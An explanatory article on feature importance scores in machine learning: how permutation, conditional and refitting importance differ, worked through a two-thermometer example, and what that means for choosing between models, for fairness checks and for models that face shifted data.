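# Feature importance scores and the choice between models

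## What is a feature importance score, and how does it enter the choice of a model?

A feature importance score measures how much one input variable matters to a predictive model, or to the outcome the model predicts. A hospital that predicts readmission from age, blood pressure and forty other measurements can compute a score for each measurement and rank them. People use these rankings to learn about the disease or market behind the data, and to choose between models.

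Feature importance has several definitions, and they can give different rankings for the same model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a data scientist who predicts daily bicycle rentals from 12 features, using 731 days of records. Her model, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), accounts for 90% of the variance in the test data. She computes two scores for each feature. The first is how much worse the predictions get when the feature's values are shuffled across days, and the second is how much worse they get when the model is trained again without the feature. Both scores are computed correctly, and both place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records in the top six, but in a different order.

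### Models, losses and data

A predictive model is a function f that takes features (input variables) x1, x2, … and returns a prediction of an outcome Y. A learning algorithm produces f from past cases that record both the features and the outcome. The loss is the average error of the predictions. For a numerical outcome, it is usually squared loss, the average of (Y − f)² over the cases. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is often the share of wrong predictions, which equals one minus the accuracy.

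A model can reach a low loss on its training data by memorising them. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the standard remedy, which is to split the data three ways. The algorithm fits each candidate model on the training data. The user then compares the candidates on the validation data, which played no part in the fitting. After choosing a model, the user runs it on the test data, untouched until then, to get one estimate of how it will do on new cases. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the validation set to a mock exam, and tuning on the test set to knowing the exam answers in advance. The split also appears in the EU's AI Act, where the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* reserve "testing data" for an independent evaluation before a system goes on the market.

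When data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation makes better use of them. The user splits the training data into k parts, trains the model k times with a different part held out each time, and averages the k validation results. The drawback is that every candidate model must be trained k times.

Model selection means choosing one model from several fitted candidates. Feature selection means choosing which features a model may use. The two decisions are linked because each subset of features produces its own candidate models, but either decision can go wrong without the other. Raschka recommends repeating feature selection inside each round of cross-validation. Selecting features once on the whole dataset uses information from the cases that will later test the model.

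The correlation between two features, x1 and x2, is their covariance, E[(x1 − μ1)(x2 − μ2)], divided by the product of their standard deviations, where E is an average over all cases and μ1 and μ2 are the features' means. It ranges from −1 to 1. A house's floor area and its number of rooms, for example, are highly correlated. A model can therefore use either in place of the other, and models that use one, the other or a mixture may have nearly the same loss.

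The other is shift, a difference between the available data and the data the model will be used on. The three-way split assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and often they don't. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. *ExSum* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a model can reach very high accuracy on medical images by detecting a watermark and ignoring the medical signal. Such ID numbers and watermarks are spurious features, which predict the outcome in the available data but not where the model will be used. Validation data can't reveal that these features are spurious, because it contains the same correlations as the training data.

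Raschka points out that a ranking of models can be right even when the accuracy estimates are far off. If every estimate is ten points too low, the order of the candidates stays the same. But a shift in the data can change their order, because it hurts only the models that rely on whatever changed. *Temporal Output Discrepancy for Loss Estimation-based Active Learning* (2022) warns that selection on validation data may fail for this reason, and proposes comparing the candidates directly on unlabelled data from the new setting. This works only if the user already has such data.

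### How scores enter the choice

Importance scores can help a user choose between models with similar validation losses, which good candidates often have. Those losses are estimates, so under a common rule, which Raschka describes, every candidate within one standard error of the best is acceptable, and the user picks among them on other grounds, usually simplicity. Someone who knows the subject can also look at each candidate's important features and reject a model that relies on something irrelevant.

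Ribeiro and colleagues argued for this using a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. Their method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single post and gives each word a weight. The words behind the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class. When they compared two classifiers for this task, the one with the higher validation accuracy was actually much worse. Importance scores may therefore be a reason to choose a model with lower validation accuracy, as well as a way to break ties. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that a publisher might prefer a slightly less accurate recommender that puts little weight on signs of clickbait.

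All this assumes that a difference between two importance lists reflects a difference between two models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared models that gave identical predictions on 24 datasets. It ranked each model's features using SHAP, a family of methods that split a single prediction into one contribution per feature. In more than a third of the comparisons, the two rankings had a rank correlation below 0.5, and the disagreement was greatest between different types of model, such as trees and linear models. The predictions were identical only in their yes-or-no labels, which is a weak kind of agreement because two models can both return "high risk" from quite different scores. Still, a user who chooses a model on accuracy alone is also choosing an explanation, probably without noticing.

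Practitioners also use importance scores to remove features from a model. The user ranks the features, drops those at the bottom, retrains on the rest, and keeps the smaller model if the validation loss stays about as low. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (Parr, Wilson and Hamrick, 2020) lists this as one of the two main reasons practitioners compute importance. The smaller model is simpler and may generalise better, but the ranking depends on the model that produced it. Parr and colleagues ran SHAP on four models of the same Boston housing data. Two of them, a random forest and a boosted tree model, agreed on the top two features, though not on their relative weight, and a third, a support vector machine, put the same two in the opposite order. Each of these three models explained more than 85% of the validation variance. A user who kept only the top-ranked feature would therefore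 keep a different one with the support vector machine than with either of the other two.

*Better Model Selection with a new Definition of Feature Importance* (Fang, Ventre and colleagues, 2020) goes furthest: it proposes choosing between tree models by an importance-based score instead of cross-validation, to avoid the repeated training that cross-validation requires.

These uses rely on the score to very different degrees. When the score breaks a tie, the candidates have already passed validation. When it guides pruning, validation comes afterwards and can catch a bad cut, at least if the cut hurts performance on the available data. When the score replaces validation, there is no other check on the choice of model.

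### What "misleading" means

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes two ways a feature ranking can mislead. A conclusion about importance may be stable but concern the wrong notion of relevance, or it may concern the right notion but be unstable because the sample is finite.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2025), an introduction from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), gives the example of a doctor who runs two importance methods on a set of biomarkers. One method ranks cholesterol first and the other ranks blood pressure first. The doctor might want to know whether a biomarker has any association with the disease, or whether it is worth measuring given that the laboratory already measures all the others. A biomarker can matter a lot for the first question and not at all for the second, and Ewald and colleagues hold that no single score can give insight into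 both. Parr and colleagues worry about a third reading, in which people treat a feature's usefulness for prediction as its effect on the outcome and base business or medical decisions on that.

More data do not help with this kind of error. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports a simulation in which some features carried the signal and others were noise. It scored the features in a random forest by impurity importance, which is the total improvement in a decision tree's training fit from splits on a feature. The signal features scored highest when the features were independent or all correlated to the same degree, but the noise features scored highest when the correlations were uneven. These were averages over 1,000 runs, so chance does not explain the result. The score correctly measured improvement in training fit, but when the correlations were uneven,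 that did not tell a user which features carried the signal.

The other kind of error is ordinary imprecision. Scores computed from thirty cases can rank temperature above humidity after one random shuffle and below it after another. Repeating the computation reveals this kind of error, and more cases or more shuffles do reduce it.

Users seem to give little thought to which explanation method they choose. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners from industry and science chose between methods and gave their reasons. They mostly relied on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched what they already believed. The second criterion is more worrying for model selection because it favours whichever score supports the model the user already likes.

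### Models A and B

A small example has all of these ingredients, and every number in it can be worked out by hand. Let x1 and x2 be standard normal features (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation 0.9. The outcome is

Y = x1 + e,

where e is noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25, independent of both features. So x2 plays no part in producing Y. It predicts Y only because it moves with x1. Ewald and colleagues use a close relative of this set-up, with Y equal to x1 and x2 a noisy copy of x1, to show that a feature can carry information about the outcome on its own and add nothing once the other feature is known.

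Model A predicts x1, and model B predicts the average, (x1 + x2)/2. Model B is reasonable if, for example, x1 and x2 are readings from two thermometers on the same wall, which many engineers would average.

A's error is Y − x1 = e, so its squared loss is the variance of the noise, 0.25. No model can do better, because the features don't predict e.

B's error is

Y − (x1 + x2)/2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + e.

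The two parts are independent and have mean 0, so their variances add. Both features have variance 1, so their covariance equals their correlation, 0.9, and the variance of x1 − x2 is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Halving a variable divides its variance by four, which gives 0.05. B's loss is therefore 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30.

Now suppose someone moves the second thermometer to another building. Its readings have the same mean and variance as before, but x2 is now independent of x1. Y still equals x1 + e. A doesn't use x2, so its loss stays at 0.25. The variance of x1 − x2 is now 1 + 1 = 2, so B's loss is 2/4 + 0.25 = 0.75.

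| | Loss at correlation 0.9 | Loss after x2 becomes independent |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: x1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model B: (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

For comparison, a model that ignores both features and always predicts 0 has a loss of 1.25, the variance of Y. Before the change, A's loss is 80% lower than this and B's is 76% lower. After the change, B's loss is only 40% lower.

Given enough validation data from before the change, the user would correctly pick A. With only 25 validation cases, however, B has the lower loss about one time in seven. Even when it doesn't, the gap of 0.05 is smaller than the standard error of A's own loss estimate (about 0.07), so the one-standard-error rule treats the two models as tied. A's simplicity is then a reason to choose it, but a user who worries that a thermometer might break could reasonably prefer B. The validation losses give no indication that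 the gap of 0.05 could become a gap of 0.50.

The user has both models and plenty of data, all collected before the thermometer moved. Which importance score could the user have computed from those data to foresee the problem with B?

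## Which different questions do importance scores answer?

Before anyone moved the second thermometer, x2 predicted the outcome well on its own, with a correlation of about 0.8, but it did not improve predictions that already used x1. A score of zero is therefore correct if the score measures what x2 adds to x1, but not if it measures how well x2 predicts the outcome alone.

Raskutti and colleagues sort importance scores by what a score of zero means. That is a good place to start because people act on zeros, either by dropping the feature or by trusting the model since it seems not to use it.

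### Five kinds of irrelevance

Let xj be the feature in question, x−j all the other features, and ⟂ "is independent of". Then xj can be irrelevant in five ways:

- Functional irrelevance: the model's predictions never change with xj. Some function g of the other features gives the same prediction everywhere, f(x) = g(x−j).
- Marginal irrelevance: xj on its own carries no information about the outcome, Y ⟂ xj.
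- Conditional irrelevance: xj carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other features carry, Y ⟂ xj | x−j.
- Risk-based irrelevance: the best achievable loss is the same without xj. If R\* is the lowest expected loss in a chosen class of models, and R\*−j is the lowest among those that don't use xj, then R\*−j = R\*.
- Causal irrelevance: intervening on xj doesn't change the distribution of the outcome, P(Y | do(xj = a)) = P(Y | do(xj = b)) for all values a and b. Here do(xj = a) means that someone sets xj to a, rather than finding it there.

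Only functional irrelevance concerns a particular fitted model. The other four notions describe the data, the world or a whole class of models, so they are the same for x2 whether the user has model A or B. In the thermometer data, x2 is marginally relevant. It is conditionally irrelevant because x1 leaves only the noise e unexplained, irrelevant in the risk-based sense because the best loss is 0.25 with or without it, and causally irrelevant because it plays no part in producing Y. But A's predictions never change with x2, while B's change by half of any change in x2. The user can't detect this difference from a score for any notion other than functional irrelevance, however much data goes into it.

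Functional irrelevance also has a local version, in which the predictions don't change with xj near one particular case. It can hold even when the global version doesn't. Raskutti and colleagues ran a digit classifier on images of zeros. For the images it classified most confidently, tiny changes to any pixel had almost no effect on the output, although the classifier depends on pixels.

### Cases that separate them

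Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let Y = x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 half of the time whatever the value of x1, so x1 is marginally irrelevant, and the same is true of x2. Together they determine Y exactly. A user who screens features one at a time would drop both and could then predict Y no better than chance.

Scores that should handle this situation can also fail. Raskutti and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on three such pairs. Refitting importance, which compares the loss with and without a feature, should have identified all six features, but it did not, because the boosted trees used to compute it had not learned the interactions from 500 cases.

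The causal definition also gives an odd result for XOR. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 flips the outcome of every case, but across the population Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so x1 is causally irrelevant by the definition above. Raskutti and colleagues list such features as causally relevant in their simulation, which is what most people would mean by the term but doesn't follow from their definition.

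Now suppose that Y = x1 and that x2 is an exact copy of x1. Each copy makes the other redundant, so both are conditionally irrelevant. The best loss is zero with either one removed, but removing both would increase it greatly. The model f(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2)/2 predicts perfectly and depends on both copies. For example, f(0, 0) = 0 but f(2, 0) = 1. No case like (2, 0) occurs in the data, so this dependence can't be detected from the model's loss.

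A feature can also predict an outcome without causing it. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, mention a cancer model with a feature for whether a person carries a lighter. If the records don't include smoking, the lighter predicts cancer and a good model will use it, but giving people lighters at random wouldn't cause cancer. Smoking is a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome.

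In another of their examples, smokers chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum for earache. Earache is unrelated to cancer, so it is marginally irrelevant. However, in a model that includes gum chewing but not smoking, earache becomes useful for predicting cancer. A gum chewer without earache is more likely to be a smoker, so earache appears to protect against cancer.

Conversely, a cause can add nothing to a model's predictions if it acts only through another feature in the model. If a drug prevents strokes purely by lowering blood pressure, including it in a model that already has blood pressure doesn't improve the predictions, even though giving people the drug lowers their risk of stroke.

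| Feature | Functional | Marginal | Conditional | Risk-based | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 in the thermometer data | irrelevant in A, relevant in B | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| x1 in Y = x1 XOR x2 | relevant | irrelevant | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| x2 as a copy of x1, in the model (x1 + x2)/2 | relevant | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
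| Lighter, with smoking unrecorded | relevant | relevant | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| Drug that acts through blood pressure | irrelevant | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | relevant |

Where the table names no model, the functional column refers to the best possible predictor.

### When the answers coincide

Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the outcome is an exact, reasonably smooth function of the features, Y = f(x), and each feature can still vary when the others stay fixed. Raskutti and colleagues prove this, but requiring an outcome without noise is stricter than necessary. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove a similar equivalence for outcomes with added noise that is independent of the features, such as Y = x1 + e. Both results concern the function behind the outcome,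 and a fitted model such as B can differ from that function.

Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide if the class of models is rich enough to contain the truth and the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the lowest average loss. To see why the class matters, let x1 be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = x2 = x1². Since x1 determines x2, x2 is conditionally irrelevant. But removing x2 from a linear model raises its lowest possible loss from zero to about 0.09, because the best it can do with x1 alone is to always predict 1/3.

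The loss matters because common choices ignore part of what a feature does. Under squared loss, only the predicted average matters, so a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome is irrelevant in the risk-based sense. Accuracy is even cruder, because a feature that moves a patient's risk from 60% to 90% never changes the yes-or-no prediction.

Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if someone assigned the feature's values at random. If xj is independent of the other features, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, but XOR is a counterexample to the converse.

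Randomisation is the easiest of these conditions to check, since the user usually knows whether the data came from an experiment. Hospital records and credit files, unlike data from clinical trials or gene-knockdown studies, don't come from experiments, so a causal reading needs assumptions that the scores can't supply. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for computing importance scores, includes the same warning. Richness is a matter of degree, and the boosted trees that missed the XOR pairs show that a flexible class also needs enough data.

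Redundancy is probably the most common obstacle. Exact copies are rare and easy to remove, but near-copies are common. Raskutti and colleagues analysed 461 tumours with 300 molecular features each, and the median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match. Such a feature can still vary on its own, so the equivalence strictly holds, but with 461 cases it is hard to tell what each feature adds. As expected, functional and conditional scores disagreed. The model's predictions changed sharply with the level of one protein, beta-catenin, but a test of conditional relevance found no evidence that it was relevant. A microRNA that barely affected the predictions did well on the same test.

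Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) also provide some indirect evidence from a wider range of data in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They report unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained models with different random seeds, and they blame correlated features. This is a preprint by independent researchers, and rankings can be unstable for other reasons, such as two features mattering equally little. The result suggests that users shouldn't assume redundancy is absent, but 68% isn't an estimate of how often it occurs.

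### A protected attribute that scores zero

Suppose a lender is choosing between two equally accurate models for approving loans. The variable G records whether an applicant belongs to an ethnic minority. The lender prefers one model because its importance score for G is zero.

If the score measures conditional relevance, the zero means only that G doesn't help to predict repayment given the other features. The model may still use G, just as B uses x2. Now suppose the zero is functional, meaning that the model never uses G. Instead, it approves everyone who lives in certain districts.

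Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay. In the majority group, the model approves 54 of those who would repay and 16 of those who wouldn't. In the minority group, it approves 30 of those who would repay and 10 of those who wouldn't. Ŷ is the model's decision. Raskutti and colleagues translate the common fairness criteria into kinds of irrelevance for G, which makes them easy to check one by one.

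| Criterion | Requirement | Does this model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ ⟂ G | No: it approves 70% of the majority and 40% of the minority |
| Equality of opportunity | Ŷ ⟂ G among those who would repay | No: 90% against 50% |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ ⟂ G given Y | No: also 40% against 25% among those who wouldn't repay |
| Proxy fairness | no feature carries its own information about G | No: the district does |
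| Individual fairness, local version | the decision doesn't change with G alone | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness, population version | do(G) doesn't change the distribution of Ŷ | Only if G has no effect on the district |

So the lender has established that two applicants who differ only in G get the same decision. This doesn't establish even individual fairness in its original sense, that similar people should get similar predictions, because two applicants on opposite sides of a district boundary can get opposite predictions here.

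Counterfactual fairness depends on facts outside the model. If landlords turn minority tenants away from the approved districts, then G affects the district and, through it, the decision. The population version in the table is also weaker than the usual definition, which concerns each individual. For example, a rule could approve minority applicants with odd house numbers and majority applicants with even ones, which is another case of XOR. Half of each group would get a loan, so the rule would pass the population test, but changing G would flip every applicant's decision.

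The lender's preference can also rule out a model that is fairer by some of these criteria. A second model could approve the same applicants plus half of the 60 minority applicants from other districts. It would approve 70% of both groups and so meet demographic parity, but it would have to use G to do this, so its score for G would not be zero.

### A minimal axiom

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that all importance measures should at least agree on which features have zero importance. Their minimal axiom is that xj has zero importance if and only if Y ⟂ xj | x−j. The axiom sets no other requirement, so two measures can satisfy it and still rank the relevant features differently.

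Defining importance by conditional dependence is attractive mainly because it is useful in practice. The features with non-zero importance form the smallest set that makes all the others uninformative, and statisticians already have tests of conditional independence that limit the rate of false discoveries. Keeping the top ten features of a ranking comes with no such guarantee.

Several well-known measures fail the axiom. Shapley values, for example, average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added, including orders in which the features correlated with it have not yet been added. When two features had a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depended on only one of them, the other still got a positive score. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also found that the measures that fail the axiom assigned importance to the calendar year in the bicycle rental data, while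 those that satisfy it assigned none. Because the year is not known for certain to be irrelevant, they added an artificial feature that was correlated with the others but irrelevant by construction, and found the same pattern.

Others have proposed stricter axioms. Verdinelli and Wasserman's, for example, require that correlation between features not affect the scores. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that this isn't always desirable. Someone who wants to know what each measurement of a house adds to a price estimate may well want floor area and number of rooms to get lower scores because they overlap.

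The minimal axiom assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others and that the noise doesn't depend on the features. The first assumption explains a dispute over permutation importance, the rise in a fixed model's loss when a feature is shuffled. Ewald and colleagues showed that permutation importance can be positive for a feature that is independent of the outcome. In their example, x2 is a copy of x1, the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model predicts x1 − x2. This is always 0, the best possible prediction, but shuffling x1 changes the predictions and raises the loss. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that permutation importance satisfies the minimal axiom. Both results are correct, because the proof excludes duplicate features such as x2.

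The proof also concerns the ideal predictor. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat a fitted model as an approximation to it, and any dependence on an irrelevant feature as estimation error. That makes sense for a scientist who wants to learn about the data, but not for someone choosing between A and B, who needs to find errors such as B's dependence on x2.

### Requirements that can't hold together

Harel and colleagues show that even modest demands on importance scores can contradict each other. Suppose an outcome depends only on height, and the data record height in both centimetres and inches. One model uses only the centimetres, another only the inches, and both are perfect. Now impose three requirements:

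- A feature that never changes a model's output has zero importance in that model.
- If a model predicts perfectly, the importance of each feature in the data equals its importance in the model.
- If a set of features has any predictive value, at least one of them has non-zero importance.

A feature can have zero importance in a model and still be important in the data. Suppose height determines the outcome and is recorded in both centimetres and inches. A model that uses only the centimetre measurement gives inches zero importance, and the reverse is true of a model that uses only inches. If these scores measured importance in the data, height would have no importance at all.

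We should surely give up the requirement that a perfect model's scores carry over to the data. People assume that they do, without noticing, whenever they read a model's ranking as a finding about a disease or a market. How a model divides weight between identical features can depend on the algorithm rather than the data. Harel and colleagues point out that ridge regression splits the weight equally, while the lasso, another form of penalised regression, puts it all on one feature.

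The minimal axiom avoids the contradiction by excluding exact duplicates, but near-duplicates are almost as bad in practice. If the correlation between the two thermometers rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the gap between the losses of A and B shrinks from 0.05 to 0.005. A gap that small would need about 800 validation cases to reach two standard errors. After someone moves the second thermometer, B's loss is 0.75 at either correlation.

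In a related result, Caraker and colleagues prove that if retraining can reverse the order of two correlated features, no single ranking can match every fitted model, stay the same after retraining and also put every pair in order. They suggest reporting the two features as tied.

A feature's importance across a dataset can also differ from the average of its importance in the individual cases. Harel and colleagues show this for marginal contribution importance, which is the largest improvement a feature makes when added to any set of other features. In one case, let a feature be worth 0 alone, while another feature is worth 1 alone and the pair is worth 2. In a second case, let either feature or both be worth 1. The feature's largest improvement is 1 in each case, so the average is 1. But if the user averages the values first, the feature is worth 0.5 alone and adds 0.5 to the other, so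 its importance is 0.5. (The printed version of this example contains arithmetic errors that don't affect the conclusion.) This result is narrower than the one about height, because it doesn't apply to scores that are themselves averages, such as Shapley values.

### Is one definition correct?

Raskutti and colleagues say that no definition is correct for every purpose. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call importance inherently subjective, which goes a little too far, because once people choose their question, some definitions are wrong for it. For example, the doctor with the biomarkers can't learn from a marginal score which of them to stop measuring or which to treat.

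The functional notion is the relevant one for choosing between A and B, but it is crude because it is all or nothing. A model whose predictions changed by a thousandth of any change in x2 would fail the test just as B does. And A depends entirely on x1, which does no harm unless someone moves the first thermometer. The user needs to know how large each dependence is and how much it could add to the loss.

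## What is measured by shuffling a feature, leaving it out, or counting its splits?

A simple way to find out how much a model's loss depends on a feature is to scramble the feature and measure the loss again. For permutation importance, the user shuffles the values of xj across the validation cases, leaves the outcome and the other features as they are, and runs the same fitted model on the scrambled data. The score is the rise in loss,

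PI(j) = E[L(Y, f(xj′, x−j))] − E[L(Y, f(x))],

where L is the loss on one case and xj′ is the value of xj from another case chosen at random. Leo Breiman introduced the score in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model. It costs one extra round of predictions per feature and requires no retraining.

### Shuffling a thermometer

Model A outputs x1 as its prediction, so shuffling x2 changes nothing and x2 scores 0. Shuffling x1 turns A's error into x1 − x1′ + e, where x1′ is the shuffled value. These three terms are independent and have variances 1, 1 and 0.25, so the loss rises from 0.25 to 2.25 and x1 scores 2.

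Model B predicts the average of x1 and x2. If the user shuffles x2, B's error becomes

Y − (x1 + x2′)/2 = x1/2 − x2′/2 + e,

which has variance 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. B's loss was 0.30, so x2 scores 0.45. If the user shuffles x1 instead, the error is (x1 − x2/2) − x1′/2 + e. The variance of x1 − x2/2 is 1 + 0.25 − 0.9 = 0.35, so the loss is 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.85 and x1 scores 0.55.

B had the same loss, 0.75, after someone moved the second thermometer to another building. Shuffling x2 has the same effect as moving the thermometer, because in both cases x2 keeps its distribution but loses its link with x1. So the user could have used permutation importance, computed on the old data, to predict how much B's loss would rise.

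The scores also show the risk in A. If someone moves the first thermometer instead, A's loss rises by 2 and B's by 0.55. Which model is better then depends on how likely each accident is. Suppose each thermometer has a probability q of being moved, and nobody moves both. A's expected loss is 0.25 + 2q, and B's is 0.30 + 0.45q + 0.55q = 0.30 + q, so B is better if q is above 5%.

This calculation works only for accidents that resemble shuffling. If the second thermometer stays on the wall but starts to read 3 units too high, B's loss rises to 2.55, which could not have been predicted from any permutation score.

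### Ratios and differences

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses a ratio instead of a difference. It defines model reliance as the loss with the feature scrambled divided by the ordinary loss, so a value of 1 means no reliance and 2 means scrambling doubles the loss. A's reliance is 2.25/0.25 = 9 on x1 and 1 on x2. B's is about 2.8 on x1 and 2.5 on x2.

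Within one model, the ratio and the difference always rank the features in the same order, because the loss before shuffling is the same for every feature. Across models or datasets, the two measures can give different orders. If the noise in Y had a variance of 2.25 instead of 0.25, shuffling x1 would still add 2 to A's loss, but the ratio would drop from 9 to 1.9. The difference is more useful to someone who wants to know how much the loss would rise if a feature failed.

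The ratio can also fall below 1, for example when a model's predictions rise with a feature that actually lowers the outcome. Scrambling the feature then improves the predictions. Fisher and colleagues point out that in that case there is usually a better model that ignores the feature.

A single shuffle gives a noisy estimate, and on average it leaves one case with its own value. Fisher and colleagues remove both problems by pairing each case with the feature value of every other case and averaging over all n(n − 1) pairs. For large datasets they suggest a version that needs less computation, which splits the cases into two halves and swaps the feature values between them.

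### Redrawing a feature given the others

Conditional importance also keeps the model fixed, but it replaces xj with a plausible value for that particular case. The user draws the new value from the distribution of xj given the other features:

CI(j) = E[L(Y, f(x̃j, x−j))] − E[L(Y, f(x))], with x̃j drawn from P(xj | x−j).

For the thermometers, x1 = 0.9x2 + d, where d is independent of x2 and has mean 0 and variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Redrawing x1 given x2 replaces d with a new independent draw d′, so the redrawn value is 0.9x2 + d′.

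A's error after redrawing x1 is d − d′ + e, so its loss rises by 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. Redrawing x2 doesn't affect A. B's error after redrawing x1 is

0.9x2 + d − (0.9x2 + d′ + x2)/2 + e = −0.05x2 + d − d′/2 + e.

Its variance is 0.0025 + 0.19 + 0.0475 + 0.25 = 0.49, so x1 scores 0.19. If the user redraws x2 in B, the error becomes 0.05x1 − d′/2 + e, with variance 0.0025 + 0.0475 + 0.25 = 0.30. This equals B's original loss, so x2 scores 0.

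B's zero follows from a general rule. If xj adds no information about Y once we know the other features, redrawing xj leaves the joint distribution of Y and all the features unchanged. Every model's loss therefore stays the same, however heavily the model uses xj. This holds even for a model whose prediction is simply x2. Its loss is 0.45, far below the 1.25 of a model that always predicts 0, yet both features have a conditional importance of zero in it. x1 scores zero because the model doesn't use it, and x2 because x1 makes it redundant in the data. Permutation importance gives x2 a score of 1.80 in the same model.

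The minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues requires this zero, but the zero does not show that B will fail if the second thermometer moves.

### Leaving a feature out

To compute refitting importance, the user trains one model with all the features and another without xj, and subtracts the first loss from the second:

RI(j) = E[L(Y, f−j(x−j))] − E[L(Y, f(x))].

Suppose the user trains by least squares on plenty of data. With both features, training produces model A, which predicts x1 and has a loss of 0.25. Without x1, the best prediction is 0.9x2, with a loss of 0.19 + 0.25 = 0.44. Without x2, the best prediction is still x1, so the loss stays at 0.25. The scores are 0.19 for x1 and 0 for x2 whether the user was planning to deploy A or B, because the calculation doesn't use B.

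Fisher and colleagues therefore call this quantity algorithm reliance. It depends on two models that share only the procedure that produced them. With more data and a more flexible procedure, the score approaches a property of the prediction problem itself.

A user might instead subtract the loss of the model in hand. For B, this gives 0.44 − 0.30 = 0.14 for x1 and 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 for x2. The negative score is useful because it means a better model exists without x2. But it measures how far B is from the best model, and doesn't show that losing the second thermometer would raise B's loss by 0.45.

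In A, the conditional score for x1 is twice the refitting score. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) derives this factor of two for linear models fitted by least squares when the features depend on each other linearly. Refitting replaces the missing x1 with its best prediction, 0.9x2, which adds error from the part of x1 that x2 doesn't predict. Redrawing x1 adds that same error, and the random part of the new value adds an equal amount.

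| Score | What it describes | Model A (x1, x2) | Model B (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | one fitted model, on cases where the feature has lost its link with the others | 2, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Conditional | one fitted model, on cases like those in the data | 0.38, 0 | 0.19, 0 |
| Refitting | the learning algorithm and the prediction problem | 0.19, 0 | 0.19, 0 |

The two refitting scores add up to only 0.19, but removing both thermometers would raise the lowest possible loss by 1.00. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing pairs of features and retraining, though forty features already make 780 pairs.

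### Cases that the model never saw

A serious drawback of shuffling is that it creates many cases that are rare in the real data. In the thermometer data, the gap between the two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and it exceeds three times that in fewer than 3 cases in 1,000. After shuffling, it exceeds the same limit in about a third of cases. A and B are simple formulas, so they treat these cases like any others. But a flexible model has learned nothing about them, so its predictions there depend on how the algorithm fills in regions without data.

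Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values creates records of pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on what the model predicts for those records.

To measure the effect, they simulated an outcome from ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1:

Y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5x7 + 0.8x8 + 1.2x9 + 1.5x10 + noise,

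where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases and ranked the features by permutation importance. With independent features, all three types of model gave the order of the coefficients. Then they set the correlation between x1 and x2 to 0.9 and left the equation alone. The forests and neural networks now ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear models kept the correct order. For a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance is on average 2βj² times the variance of the feature, where βj is its coefficient, and correlation doesn't enter this formula.

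In a second version, x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, which should have put them below x3, x4 and x5. Larger samples restored the right order when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, x1 and x2 still ranked too high even with 5,000 cases.

The explanation comes from a third simulation, almost identical to the thermometer example, in which Y = x1 + noise and x2 is irrelevant but correlated with x1 at 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 cases. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended only on x1. But shuffling can produce a case with a high x1 and a low x2. No training case lies nearby, so each tree predicts the average of a group of cases at one end of the data or the other. Some trees predict a high value because they split on x1, and others predict a low value because they split on x2. The forest averages the two, so its prediction changes with x2. Neural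 networks fail differently, because the predictions of networks trained on fresh samples vary widely far from the data, and these erratic predictions raise the loss after shuffling.

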